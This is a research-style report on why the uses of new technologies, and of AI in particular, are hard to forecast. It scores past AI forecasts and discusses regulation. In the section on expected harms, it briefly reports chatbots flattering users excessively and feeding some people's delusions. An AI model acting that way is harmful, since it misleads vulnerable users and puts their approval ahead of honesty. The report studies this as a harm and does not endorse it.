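Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that even after engineers have proved that an invention works, people usually can't tell how it will be used. They still have to find out what it is good for, what else it needs and who will pay for it. Rosenberg was disagreeing with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had assumed that whoever first brings an invention to market settles the hard questions and leaves the rest to imitators. Rosenberg preferred to call people ignorant of the answers rather than uncertain about them, because they lack even a slightly informative probability distribution over the answers. Taken literally, this means that forecasts of use do no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), which is a much stronger claim than that they are often wrong.

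### Four obstacles

New inventions are usually crude at first. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers in 1949, and Rosenberg thinks he was roughly right about machines like ENIAC. But Watson didn't foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar mistake in 1940, when it called gas turbines for aircraft impractical because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

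But both of these are mistakes about performance, and better forecasts of performance would have corrected them. They show that people who misjudge how good a device will become also misjudge its uses, which is a weaker point than Rosenberg's main one. The other three obstacles would remain even if a forecaster knew exactly how well the invention itself would perform.

The use of an invention may depend on other inventions and changes. Dynamos made electricity cheaper from the early 1880s, but factories also needed electric motors and then new floor plans, because they had arranged their machines to suit steam or water power. Firms with usable old buildings put off the change. Only a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, and three quarters did by 1930. Productivity gains became significant in the 1920s, about forty years after electricity began to get cheaper.

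Inventors also tend to work on one narrow problem, and the solution turns out to suit other problems. British engineers built the first steam engines to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of them only as pumps, but their main use in the United States before the Civil War was transport. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions and by the 1990s were using them for more than twenty conditions, including alcoholism. Howard Aiken, who built some of the earliest computers, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

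People imagine a new technology as part of the system they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s, people expected railways to serve places too hilly for canals and to feed traffic into the canal system. Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages between two points, so he had no reason to think about broadcasting. David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, knew far less than Marconi about the physics of radio, but he saw that it could bring news and music into every home.

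### From the laser to the telephone cable

Most of these obstacles applied to the laser. Albert Einstein worked out the underlying physics in 1916, and the first lasers followed about 45 years later. The laser didn't obviously replace any older device whose uses a forecaster could start from. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the idea because light waves had never been important to communications.

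A telephone company had little use for light without something to carry it. Optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that guides light, existed in the early 1960s, and doctors were beginning to use it to look inside the gut, but it lost far too much light to carry telephone calls over any distance. The telephone company AT&T began field trials with better fibre in the mid-1970s. Even then, its importance wasn't obvious to people who studied the industry. A 1981 book on telecommunications that Rosenberg calls excellent doesn't discuss fibre optics at all. The first transatlantic fibre cable went into service in 1988 and could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable in 1966.

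The use that Rosenberg considers the laser's most profound therefore took nearly thirty years to arrive, about the longest horizon this report considers. To predict it in the early 1960s, someone would have had to expect a huge improvement in a component of medical instruments, and then think of combining that component with a light source that hardly anyone had a use for yet. During the same three decades, people also put lasers into printers, compact disc players and cloth-cutting machines, and used them in eye surgery.

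To predict how an invention will be used, a forecaster has to foresee the technologies that will compete with it as well as those that will complement it. Communications satellites seemed promising until optical fibre unexpectedly provided huge, reliable capacity in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s, electronic image sensors were starting to replace fibre in the medical instruments where it had first proved useful.

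Bell's patent department refused only at first, so somebody there evidently did see a connection with telephones, which makes the story a little less damning. The idea of using light for communication was available in the early 1960s, but it was much harder to know that this use would matter more than the others.

### What later accounts add

In a comment published with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr compared the history of technology to evolution and borrowed the biologists' term exaptation, which describes a trait that arises under one set of pressures and later serves a different function. The rubber O-ring is an example from engineering. According to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996), the inventor Niels Christensen perfected it for car brakes and patented it in 1937. From 1940 it stopped the hydraulic leaks that had made retractable aircraft landing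 gear expensive to maintain.

Rosenberg's steam engine is also an exaptation, so the term alone adds little. Mokyr's comment is more useful on selection. A forecaster has to predict which inventions will appear and which of those will survive, and nobody understands either process well. Mokyr reports that 70% of new supermarket products disappear within a year. The need for a product may even emerge after the invention becomes feasible, as perhaps happened with Sony's Walkman. Studying people's existing needs would not reveal such a need in advance. Mokyr does allow for negative predictions. For example, a biologist who doesn't know which insects will survive can still be sure that a 300-pound insect would not.

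Mokyr also thinks Rosenberg left out opposition to new technology. Inventors have to ask whether a regulator will approve a device and whether somebody will sue them. In France, angry neighbours burned down the workshop of Barthélemy Thimonnier, who had invented a sewing machine. The nuclear excavation that Kahn and Wiener expected also depended on acceptance by regulators and the public.

The problems that inventors will work on are often easier to predict than the solutions. *Perpetual Uncertainty* describes how inventors concentrate on bottlenecks, where one lagging part holds back a whole system. In the 1930s, American aircraft designers wanted more speed, but drag from the landing gear limited it. Some enclosed the wheels in streamlined covers and others made them retract. Retraction won on fast aircraft after about a decade of trials. Someone in 1930 could reasonably have predicted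 that designers would try to reduce this drag, but not which method would win.

In *Failed Technology Futures* (2000), Frank Geels and Wim Smit examined mistaken forecasts, many of them about how information technology would change traffic and transport. Forecasters often assumed that the new technology would replace the old activity, so that people who could work and shop from home would travel less. They overlooked the new activities that a technology creates and the other reasons people have for going to an office or a shop. This extends Rosenberg's point about old systems from devices to habits. Geels and Smit also argue that forecasts help to attract money and attention to a technology, which gives forecasters a motive to promise too much. Some bad forecasts were therefore probably not the honest failures of imagination that Rosenberg takes them to be.

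A forecast can also go wrong if the problem a technology was meant to solve no longer exists by the time the technology is ready. Trott, Ortt and Van Der Duin, in *Failed technology management*, call this "future technology myopia". The risk is presumably greater for longer-range forecasts.

### Three forecasts of use that did well

Some people in the 1960s foresaw the uses of computers better than their performance, which suggests that people are less ignorant of future uses than Rosenberg claims. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay describes futurologists who expected real-time credit and banking systems, and perhaps even pocket telephones, but did not expect computers to become so small or processing so cheap.

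A fuller test is *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), in which MIT professor Martin Greenberger compared computing to electricity because both can do an enormous range of jobs. He expected large "information utilities" to sell computing over communication lines to homes and businesses. Barring unforeseen obstacles, he thought such a service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. A mid-1960s article in Time also predicted that computing would become a kind of public utility.

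His coverage was very good. He named about fifteen uses, including card payments with instant credit checks, automated stock trading, shopping from home, online libraries and hospital records. Most of them are now ordinary. He even foresaw that a company could earn money twice from a sale, by processing the payment and then selling the data. But he did not list personal messages, and he did not suggest games as a service, though he knew computers could play them.

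Greenberger didn't rank the uses, so we can judge how much weight he gave each one only by the space he devoted to it. Payments, insurance, stock trading and simulation each got a section, while home shopping got half a line. He expected managers to order simulations as easily as dialling a telephone number, but simulation never became a mass service of that kind. He was also somewhat early on timing. American census figures put internet access at about four in ten households in 2000, compared with roughly eight in ten that had a telephone in the early 1960s.

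His worst predictions were about who would own and run the service. He thought the cost of equipment and software might favour a regulated monopoly. If private companies ran the industry instead, he expected one or two giants to dominate it. At the time, three cents bought about thirty thousand additions. He expected that to improve, but never considered that households might buy their own computers. They did, and for decades much computing took place on people's desks. A few very large companies now rent out computing from central data centres, so his forecast looks better today than it would have in 1990. His mistake about ownership seems to have come from the same mistake about performance that Kay noticed.

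Paul Baran, an engineer who helped invent the technology behind the internet, made a more systematic attempt. In a 1970 study for the Institute for the Future, he surveyed experts about thirty services that two-way communication lines might bring into the home by 1990. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979) reprints the list and explains the method. The experts answered questionnaires anonymously, saw the combined results and answered again. They also estimated the size of the market for each service.

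Nearly all thirty services now exist in some form, including online banking, personalized newspapers, films on request, grocery orders, restaurant reservations and paid work from home. Word processing removed most of the need for one of them, a remote secretary who would type dictated letters. The list contains no games and nothing that ordinary people would make and publish for each other.

The list of thirty services was more accurate in what it included than in how much weight it gave to each kind of service. Four of the thirty were forms of teaching, and only one, the film and theatre library, was plainly entertainment. By 1979 the British Post Office was selling Prestel, an early online service that displayed pages of text on a television set. According to people who worked on it, games earned the most money and encyclopedia-style information earned far less. Hough and Associates also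 found that services in the same category did not succeed or fail together. A single service, such as pay television or home security, would take off while similar ones lagged.

The survey also got the timing wrong. Baran's account of it, *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), predicts a market that starts around 1980 and grows to $20 billion a year. By 1975 he was already explaining the lack of progress. *An Evolutionary Approach*, a paper on two-way cable television, attributes it to a circular problem in which investors wanted to see working technology and engineers needed investors' money to build it. The paper also cites regulation, radio interference and the price of home terminals. Broadband did not reach many homes until around 2000. IFTF's *Forecasting the Internet*, a tribute from the institute Baran co-founded, acknowledges that many of the uses he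 described arrived only in the decade before it was published, more than forty years after the survey.

| | Greenberger, 1964 | Baran's survey, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 15 uses, most of them now ordinary. No personal messages or games as services. | 30 uses, nearly all of which now exist. No games or user-made material. |
| Weighting | No ranking. Finance and simulation got the most space, and home shopping got half a line. | Four kinds of teaching and one plain entertainment service. Games led on Prestel. |
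| Timing | Somewhat early. The service was about half as common in 2000 as he expected. | Expected a start around 1980, but most services came 15 or more years later. |

These scores involve a lot of judgement, and a grader who required the details to be right would give lower ones. For instance, Baran's panel imagined household mail arriving by home fax machine. Still, both forecasters did much better than chance at naming uses, which suggests that they had some useful information.

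### Did Rosenberg pick the failures?

Rosenberg calls his own evidence "anecdotal", but says he deliberately included many of the century's most important innovations. The economist Luc Soete, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, suspected that historians notice a technology because its effects surprised people. If so, a collection of famous cases will contain too many surprises. Soete wanted a full list of the major technologies of the past two centuries, with a clear rule for what counts as major. Measuring how often forecasts of use fail would require something like that list and a fair sample of what people predicted for each technology.

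Soete doesn't mention a second kind of selection. For any famous invention, a historian can usually find both a foolish forecast and a good one. On the computer, Rosenberg quotes Watson and Aiken, while Greenberger cites the engineer Vannevar Bush, who predicted in 1945 that future calculating machines would be fast, versatile and easy to adapt to many operations. Sarnoff was right about radio and Marconi was wrong, but someone in 1920 would have had to know which of them to believe.

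Greenberger and Baran are not a fair sample either, since people remember them for how much they predicted correctly. They also made their predictions later than Rosenberg's pessimists. When Aiken spoke in 1956, businesses had only just begun to use computers. By 1964 more than twenty thousand were in use in the United States, companies already ran their payrolls on them, and one large insurer reportedly planned to link 114 terminals to a central machine. Greenberger was partly extending uses he could already see. This fits Rosenberg's point about crude beginnings, and suggests that the ignorance he describes is greatest in an invention's first years and then lessens.

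Soete also doubted that all technologies are equally unpredictable. He thought drug research depended much more on trial and error than chip design, which followed a fairly steady engineering path. His view fits the better record of long-range forecasts in information technology. Rosenberg's cases show that people who understand a working invention can still miss its main use, but not that they usually do. His claim that forecasters have no informative probabilities at all is probably too strong.

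### What changes when a technology is general-purpose

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, has many different uses across many industries and leads to further inventions in each of them. This generality seems to make the basic task of naming uses easier, even though there are more of them to name. Someone who grasped in 1964 that computers could handle any kind of information could have listed the things people already did with information, such as banking, teaching and shopping. Forecasters had no such starting point for the early laser, because nobody yet knew its general function.

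A list of possible uses is easy to write but gives little indication of which uses will matter most. Suppose that five of Baran's thirty services would account for most of the market. There are 142,506 ways to choose five from thirty, and a funder who split the money equally among all thirty would spend only a sixth of it on those five. Longer lists make this worse. In 1970 the Stanford Research Institute listed about 400 possible communication services and explicitly gave no probabilities for them. An equal split over that list would put just over 1% of the money into any five services. Nine years later, Hough and Associates, whose founder had helped to write the list, reported that firms had adopted a great many of the business services but that almost none of the home services existed.

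Even the list of 400 entries did not specifically include pay television or text services like Prestel, both of which had appeared by 1979. Baran's panel missed games and material made by users. Forecasters seem good at imagining existing activities on a new technology and much worse at imagining the new activities that grow up around it. Playing games on a home terminal was a new form of an old pastime, but millions of people publishing to one another every day had no close precedent in 1970.

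Generality makes the familiar uses of a technology easy to list but leaves their order of importance very hard to predict. If an AI system could do any task a person can do, the list of its uses would be close to a list of everything people do now. A safety researcher could not set priorities from this list, and it would still leave out anything people began to do only because the system existed.

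## How earlier forecasts of AI's uses turned out

Few forecasts of AI's uses have been precise enough to check. Four from the past thirteen years come close. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by a panel of seventeen experts for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, described how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030. OpenAI's *Better language models* (February 2019), which introduced the language model GPT-2, listed uses that the model's developers hoped for and others that they feared. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) is a story that runs year by year from 2022 to 2026.

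These forecasts have shorter horizons than twenty to thirty years. Frey and Osborne looked perhaps a decade or two ahead, the Stanford panel fourteen years, Kokotajlo five, and OpenAI's developers mainly to the near term. But all four are about what people would do with AI, so they are more relevant to this report's question than most older forecasts.

### What people use AI for now

The most detailed figures on present use come from companies that sell AI. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI researchers and academic economists published in September 2025, covers the consumer version of OpenAI's chatbot. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using it each week. Software sorted a sample of their messages by topic, and nearly 80% fell into three groups: practical guidance, looking for information, and writing. About 10% were requests for tutoring or teaching. Programming made up 4.2%,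 relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

Programming is far more prominent in Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the company's Claude models. In the September 2025 edition, computing and mathematical tasks, which are mostly programming, made up about 36% of conversations on the consumer app.

The two companies have different customers and count different things, so their figures don't contradict each other. But the figures make it hard to say which uses matter most, even today. Someone planning a holiday might send twenty messages, while a programmer might send one and leave the system to work for an hour. Ranking uses by messages, hours, money or potential harm would give a different order each time. Neither company's figures include AI that nobody talks to, such as the software that reads scans, flags stolen credit cards or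 picks the next video. A forecaster who expected such AI to be widespread could be right, and neither dataset would show it.

### Who foresaw assistants and programming

Frey and Osborne's forecast is the only one of the four with a probability for every item. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations as open to automation or not. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels from descriptions of how much each job requires skills they expected to be hard for computers, namely perceiving and handling objects in untidy places, creativity, and dealing with other people. They applied the model to all 702 occupations and concluded that about 47% of American employment was at risk.

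The model gave a probability of about 4% to writers and authors and to application software developers, 89% to taxi drivers, and 79% to heavy truck drivers. Yet by 2025 writing and programming were among the most common uses of AI at work, while nearly all trucks still had drivers. For these occupations, the ranking was nearly the reverse of the order in which people started using AI.

Frey and Osborne, however, were forecasting whether computers could take over a whole job, and an AI that drafts half of a developer's code has not done that. They were also estimating what would be technically possible, not what employers would choose to do, although people have often quoted their 47% figure as a forecast of lost jobs. The forecast is hard to score even as an estimate of what is technically possible, because no public event marks when a job becomes automatable. Their model's high AUC, about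 0.9, measures how well it reproduced labels that people had chosen in 2013, when nobody knew whether those labels were right.

The One Hundred Year Study panel did not list programming among AI's uses in any of the eight areas of life it covered. It mentioned programming only as a subject that AI might help to teach or grade. The panel came closer to foreseeing chat assistants. It thought free-form conversation could make AI a useful assistant for doctors, and it expected people to talk to robots and entertainment systems in an increasingly natural way. But it did not describe a single assistant that one person would use for unrelated tasks, such as asking about a rash, filling in a tax form and writing a birthday poem.

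The omission follows from what the panel believed about the technology. It saw no sign of a "general purpose" AI in 2016, and wrote that each application took years of specialised research. If that had remained true, listing separate application areas would have been a sensible way to forecast. The panel also expected some older approaches to AI to return as people ran into the limits of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. Instead, researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and developers then built single models that could do thousands of tasks without being specially built for each one. The case fits Brey's point that mistakes about a technology carry over to its applications, because the panel knew a great deal about hospitals and schools but expected the wrong kind of AI.

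OpenAI's developers did better in 2019, when they already had a working language model. They listed four beneficial uses: writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation and better speech recognition. The first two describe a large part of what ChatGPT's users now do. The list left out programming, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up*, a developer called DeepTabNine built a code-completion tool on GPT-2 in June 2019, four months after the list appeared. In August, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) named programming, along with prose and poetry, as something language models could help with.

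The people who built GPT-2 seem to have overlooked coding, which became one of the most valuable uses of its successors, and an outsider found it almost at once. As in Rosenberg's cases, understanding the technology was not enough to foresee its uses. But people found this use much sooner than they found the laser's, because a programmer could try GPT-2 on code in an afternoon.

Kokotajlo had the advantage of writing after GPT-3, a much stronger model from 2020. *What 2026 looks like* predicted that in 2022 chatbots would have few important applications and people would pay for them because they were fun, while developers dreamed of assistants that could go online and buy a USB stick for you. It predicted that these assistants would arrive in 2026. In an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo judged that this had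 come true on schedule. He had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and now puts the figure in the billions.

Kokotajlo described his method as asking what the obvious next step would be, given existing technology. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot with some more training. A chatbot can then learn to write notes to itself before it answers, and several chatbots can check one another's work. This method worked for the technical steps, though he thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

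It worked less well where the outcome depended on what would sell. He had expected assistants to play video games with their users, because researchers already knew how to train AI on games. He told Collier that he should have estimated the cost. Processing the constant stream of images that most games require, often in real time, is very expensive, and few customers would pay much more for it. A rough calculation in 2021 might have revealed the mistake, so it was probably foreseeable.

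### Eight areas of city life

The Stanford panel's forecast is the fullest of the four and covers markets and institutions the most. The project behind it plans to publish a new assessment every five years for at least a century, and its organisers hoped later panels would learn from the first one's failures as well as its successes. The second panel looked back at the first report in 2021. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) compared the two reports' concerns in general terms but did not assess the forecasts one by one. One researcher, Julie Shah, sat on both panels.

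The table compares the 2016 expectations with the situation in late 2026. The verdicts are rough because the panel gave hardly any numbers. They are also provisional because 2030 is more than three years away.

| Area | What the panel expected by 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Self-driving cars are commonplace, fewer people own cars, and traffic jams and parking problems disappear | Well behind. Driverless taxis run in a number of cities, but most people still drive themselves. |
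| Home and service robots | Robots deliver packages and clean offices, but cost keeps them to narrow jobs | The caution was justified. The vacuum cleaner is still the typical home robot. |
| Healthcare | Software sorts scans or gives a second opinion, and radiology is not fully automated | Largely right |
| Education | Tutoring software, online courses and virtual reality spread, and teachers stay | Right about tutoring and teachers, but much of the tutoring comes from general chatbots. Virtual reality is marginal. |
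| Poorer communities | Predictive models help agencies to target help, for example against lead poisoning | Too vague to score |
| Public safety | Cities rely heavily on smart cameras, drones and predictions of crime | Mixed. Los Angeles and Santa Cruz both dropped predictive policing software in 2020. |
| Work | AI takes over tasks before whole jobs, and drivers are among those it replaces | Right about tasks, too early about drivers |
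| Entertainment | More personalised and interactive, with tools that let amateurs make films and music | Largely right |

The panel covered these areas well, except that it left out a general assistant and programming. Its emphasis was less accurate. It did not rank its eight areas, but about half of the 24 pages on them cover transport and healthcare. It also sounded most confident about transport, citing a forecast that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020 and warning that they might arrive so suddenly that the public would need time to adjust.

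The panel had a reason for this confidence. In 2004, every team failed a US government contest to have a car drive itself across a stretch of desert. By the time the panel met, Google's cars had covered 1.5 million miles on public roads. As the panel pointed out, few people in 2000 had expected companies to be deploying autonomous cars by 2015. The panel seems to have extrapolated from this surprising progress and underestimated how long it takes to turn a car that usually drives well into a service that a company can run profitably in any city. It discussed hackers, liability and drivers who stop paying attention, but did not push its forecast back much to account for them. Kokotajlo made the opposite mistake and, by his own account, had no self-driving cars in his story at all.

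In healthcare, the panel paid more attention to the obstacles. It observed that the FDA was slow to approve diagnostic software, that privacy law made it hard to pool patients' data, and that hospitals had little reason to buy a program if a radiologist would still have to look at every image. It therefore expected software that would help sort or check scans, and doubted that full automation would come within fifteen years. This forecast was much better than the well-known one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The panel knew no more about image recognition than other experts, so it probably did better because it considered who would buy the software and who would have to approve it.

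Several of the panel's best forecasts were about what would not happen. It didn't expect computers to replace teachers in schools, or flying and swimming drones to become an ordinary way to travel. These forecasts have held up, though they were not difficult. Anyone who assumes that hospitals and schools will look much the same in fifteen years will be right about most of what happens there. The panel arguably did better than that assumption in healthcare and entertainment, and worse in transport.

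The panel also limited what it could get right by leaving out military uses and looking only at North America. Littman and colleagues noted that by 2021 governments were treating AI as a question of national security and regions were taking increasingly different approaches to regulating it.

### Harms that people expected

*A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, quotes the four harmful uses that GPT-2's developers listed: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. Because of these concerns, OpenAI at first withheld the full model, then released larger and larger versions over the following months while it looked for signs of misuse. When it published the largest version in November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, although people had discussed using the model for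 spam and phishing.

People have since used language models for all four purposes, so the list was correct about what it covered. It was early, though, because GPT-2 was not yet reliable enough to be much help to a fraudster. It is harder to judge how much weight the four harms deserved, and Kokotajlo's story is the better test of this because it predicted large effects. He expected AI-written propaganda to grow so much between 2024 and 2026 that political groups would split off into separate internets, each with its own technology.

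Kokotajlo told Collier that his propaganda forecast had basically missed. He suggested that he had extended a trend from 2021, when technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left. He thought AI would make this more effective and that conservatives would leave and build their own services. Instead, companies became less keen on policing speech, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and people with opposing views mostly stayed on the same sites. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, also counts the forecast as a failure in his post *Introducing AI 2027*.

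Nobody can be sure how badly Kokotajlo's forecast about automated propaganda failed. He pointed out that the people who know how well such propaganda works are the ones running it, and they don't publish. He thought its effect could be negligible, or could be as large as he had predicted without anyone having noticed. A forecast about covert activity may stay unresolved long after its date has passed, which is a particular problem for safety because people try to hide many of the worst uses of AI.

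OpenAI's developers asked what malicious people might do with the model, so their list left out harm to willing users from an ordinary product. By 2026 Collier and Kokotajlo were discussing excessive flattery by chatbots and the delusions some people develop after long conversations with them. The Stanford panel had come a little closer to this concern. It worried that AI-driven entertainment would replace contact between people, and wrote that few had predicted how many hours people would spend interacting with a screen.

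If a funder in 2019 had divided a safety budget equally among the four harms OpenAI had listed, all of the money would have gone to work on fakes, impersonation and spam. Some of that work would have been useful, but none of it would have addressed a chatbot that agrees with everything a lonely person tells it. This harm came from the dialogue agent, the use that OpenAI's developers had foreseen best. They correctly expected people to want one, but did not yet know what living with one would be like.

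### A list of uses written into law

When lawmakers regulate a technology by its uses, they are making a forecast, because they have to decide in advance which uses will matter. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act in this form. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses in eight areas:

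- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure such as water and electricity
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit
- policing
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

AI that served as a safety component in products such as medical devices also counted as high-risk. For most chatbots, the draft required little more than telling people they were talking to a machine.

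The list identified consequential uses quite well. Employers use AI to screen applicants, lenders use it to judge borrowers, and the final law kept all eight areas. The drafters also allowed for uses they had not foreseen by giving the Commission the power to add high-risk uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas.

The draft Act had no suitable category for a system without a particular purpose. The same language model can screen job applications, mark essays and chat about football, and the company that builds it may not know which of these its customers will use it for. The member states began to add provisions on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament pushed for stronger ones in 2023. The final Act of 2024 places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, however the models are used. The strictest duties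 apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Within three years, lawmakers had added a second set of rules based on a model's properties rather than its intended use. Developers may find ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, which would weaken a threshold based on it. But such a threshold relies on predicting a technical trend, and forecasters have generally predicted technical trends better than uses.

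In 2016, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study panel assumed, as the Act's first drafters later did, that each AI application would be built separately. The panel concluded instead that regulating AI in general would be misguided, because the risks differ so much between areas, and preferred to leave each industry to its own regulator. That advice made sense under the panel's assumption, but it left the same gap for general-purpose models as the Commission's draft did.

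The EU also misjudged the timing. The duties for high-risk uses, which rested on a list of uses, were due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The duties on general-purpose models, which the April 2021 draft did not include, had already taken effect in August 2025.

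### From five years to twenty-five

Of the four forecasts, only Kokotajlo's story allows a rough check on how accuracy falls as predictions reach further ahead. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the predictions for the story's first three years.

| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
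| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader relied mainly on intuition and changed some marks after comments from Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's collaborators, so the score isn't fully independent. The numbers are also small. Even so, the decline is steep, and the grader had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than those about society at large. Kokotajlo predicted some events too late and others too early. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he had predicted, and AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. New chip factories took longer to build than he expected.

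Extending this decline to 2050 would be a mistake. Kokotajlo's 44% after about three years is the same as Asimov's hit rate over thirty years or more, but the two tasks were not equally hard. Kokotajlo was predicting details of a fast-moving industry, many of which a thirty-year forecaster would never attempt. Like Greenberger and Baran, he also gets attention partly because he predicted so much correctly, so his record isn't a fair sample of what people wrote about AI in 2021.

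Some recent forecasts of adoption are more systematic. The Forecasting Research Institute published several with measured baselines when it launched its expert panel in late 2025. The median expert expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips, up from well under 1%. The experts also expected 15% of adults to use AI every day for companionship or emotional support by 2030, and 30% by 2040.

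These forecasts are much easier to score than the Stanford panel's, because someone can count ride-hailing trips, whereas "commonplace" could mean almost anything. If the median is about right, most ride-hailing trips in 2030 will still have a human driver, as will most trips in private cars, and the Stanford panel's forecast for transport will have failed by a wide margin. But the institute's staff wrote the questions, and they could ask only about uses that already existed. The answers will eventually give evidence about calibration and timing, but not about whether experts can name a use that nobody has thought of, which the Stanford panel failed to do.

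Longer horizons may also change how people forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity and gave them four months to persuade one another. Neither group changed its forecasts much. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. Their questions were about catastrophe rather than everyday use, but people forecasting AI deployment in 2050 would also run little risk of embarrassment.

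Many errors of timing don't matter if the question is only whether a use will exist at all in twenty-five years. The Stanford panel's self-driving cars are late for 2030, but they might well be commonplace by 2045, and a forecaster in 2016 who had named that date could have turned out right. A longer horizon therefore makes it easier to forecast uses that people can already picture.

Knowing today's methods doesn't help to predict uses that depend on a different kind of technology. OpenAI's developers and Kokotajlo foresaw the general assistant better than the Stanford panel did, and part of the reason must be their shorter horizon. But they also knew that language models worked, which the panel didn't know when it wrote only three years before GPT-2. Anyone who forecasts the uses of AI in 2050 has to assume either that today's methods will still be in use, which would put the forecaster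 in Kokotajlo's position, or that something else will have replaced them, which is much closer to the panel's position in 2016.

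## What incentives and institutions reveal about a distant deployment

A forecaster who can't name the uses of AI in 2050 may still be able to say something about them. If future systems can do any intellectual job, perhaps it doesn't matter which job they do first. This kind of reasoning doesn't depend on the technical paradigm, which is a great advantage over such a long horizon. AI systems would have much the same customers whether they were built on transformers or on something not yet invented.

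### The argument from generality

In its strongest version, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A fully general AI system can do any cognitive task more cheaply than a person can.
2. Buyers adopt whatever does the job more cheaply.
3. The uses of such a system will therefore spread across all cognitive work.
4. So nobody needs to predict which uses will come first.

In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky similarly finds the early commercial uses of AI very hard to predict, and in some ways harder than its longer-run consequences. To predict an early use, a forecaster has to compare AI with every other way of doing the task and judge how easily people could change their habits. By contrast, he thinks very general economic reasoning is enough to predict explosive progress if people can cheaply copy a system that does research and development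 as well as a human. He compares this to predicting that the planet will warm, which is easier than predicting whether it will rain next weekend.

A climate forecast averages over many days, so errors about individual days tend to cancel out. Errors about individual uses of AI may also cancel out if the question is how much the economy will produce. But someone designing a safeguard for one of those uses can't rely on that, just as a farmer can't use a climate model to choose a day for the harvest. Karnofsky also assumed for that essay that transformative AI would arrive in a world much like today's, and did not claim that anyone can infer the institutions of 2050.

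The premise about cost is stronger than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so employers could still have good reason to hire people for most jobs after such a system exists. Even a system that outperforms people at every task may cost more than they do for some tasks. If computing power is scarce, a hotel that wants AI to answer its telephone has to outbid a company that wants the same chips to design drugs, and a receptionist may cost less.

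Ability is also uneven. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors propose that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. The difference matters most in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A small improvement can therefore make a whole class of jobs feasible, and it is hard to know which ones will still be out of reach in 2050. A "fully general" system has no such gaps by definition, so the argument applies only after the last gap has closed, and people will have deployed a lot of powerful AI by then.

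Buyers don't always adopt the cheaper option, either. A hospital that replaces its radiologists may take on their legal liability as well as their work. The law reserves some tasks, such as jury service, for people, and some customers will prefer a person even when a machine performs better. Firms also have to reorganise before a new technology pays off, as American factories did with electric power. Much of that reorganising can start only when a good enough system goes on sale, so firms may not have the full twenty to thirty years to adapt. If such a system goes on sale in 2045, they will have had only five years by 2050.

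"All cognitive work" can grow to include new activities. The uses of AI with the largest effects may be things that nobody does yet, like the games that Baran's panel missed.

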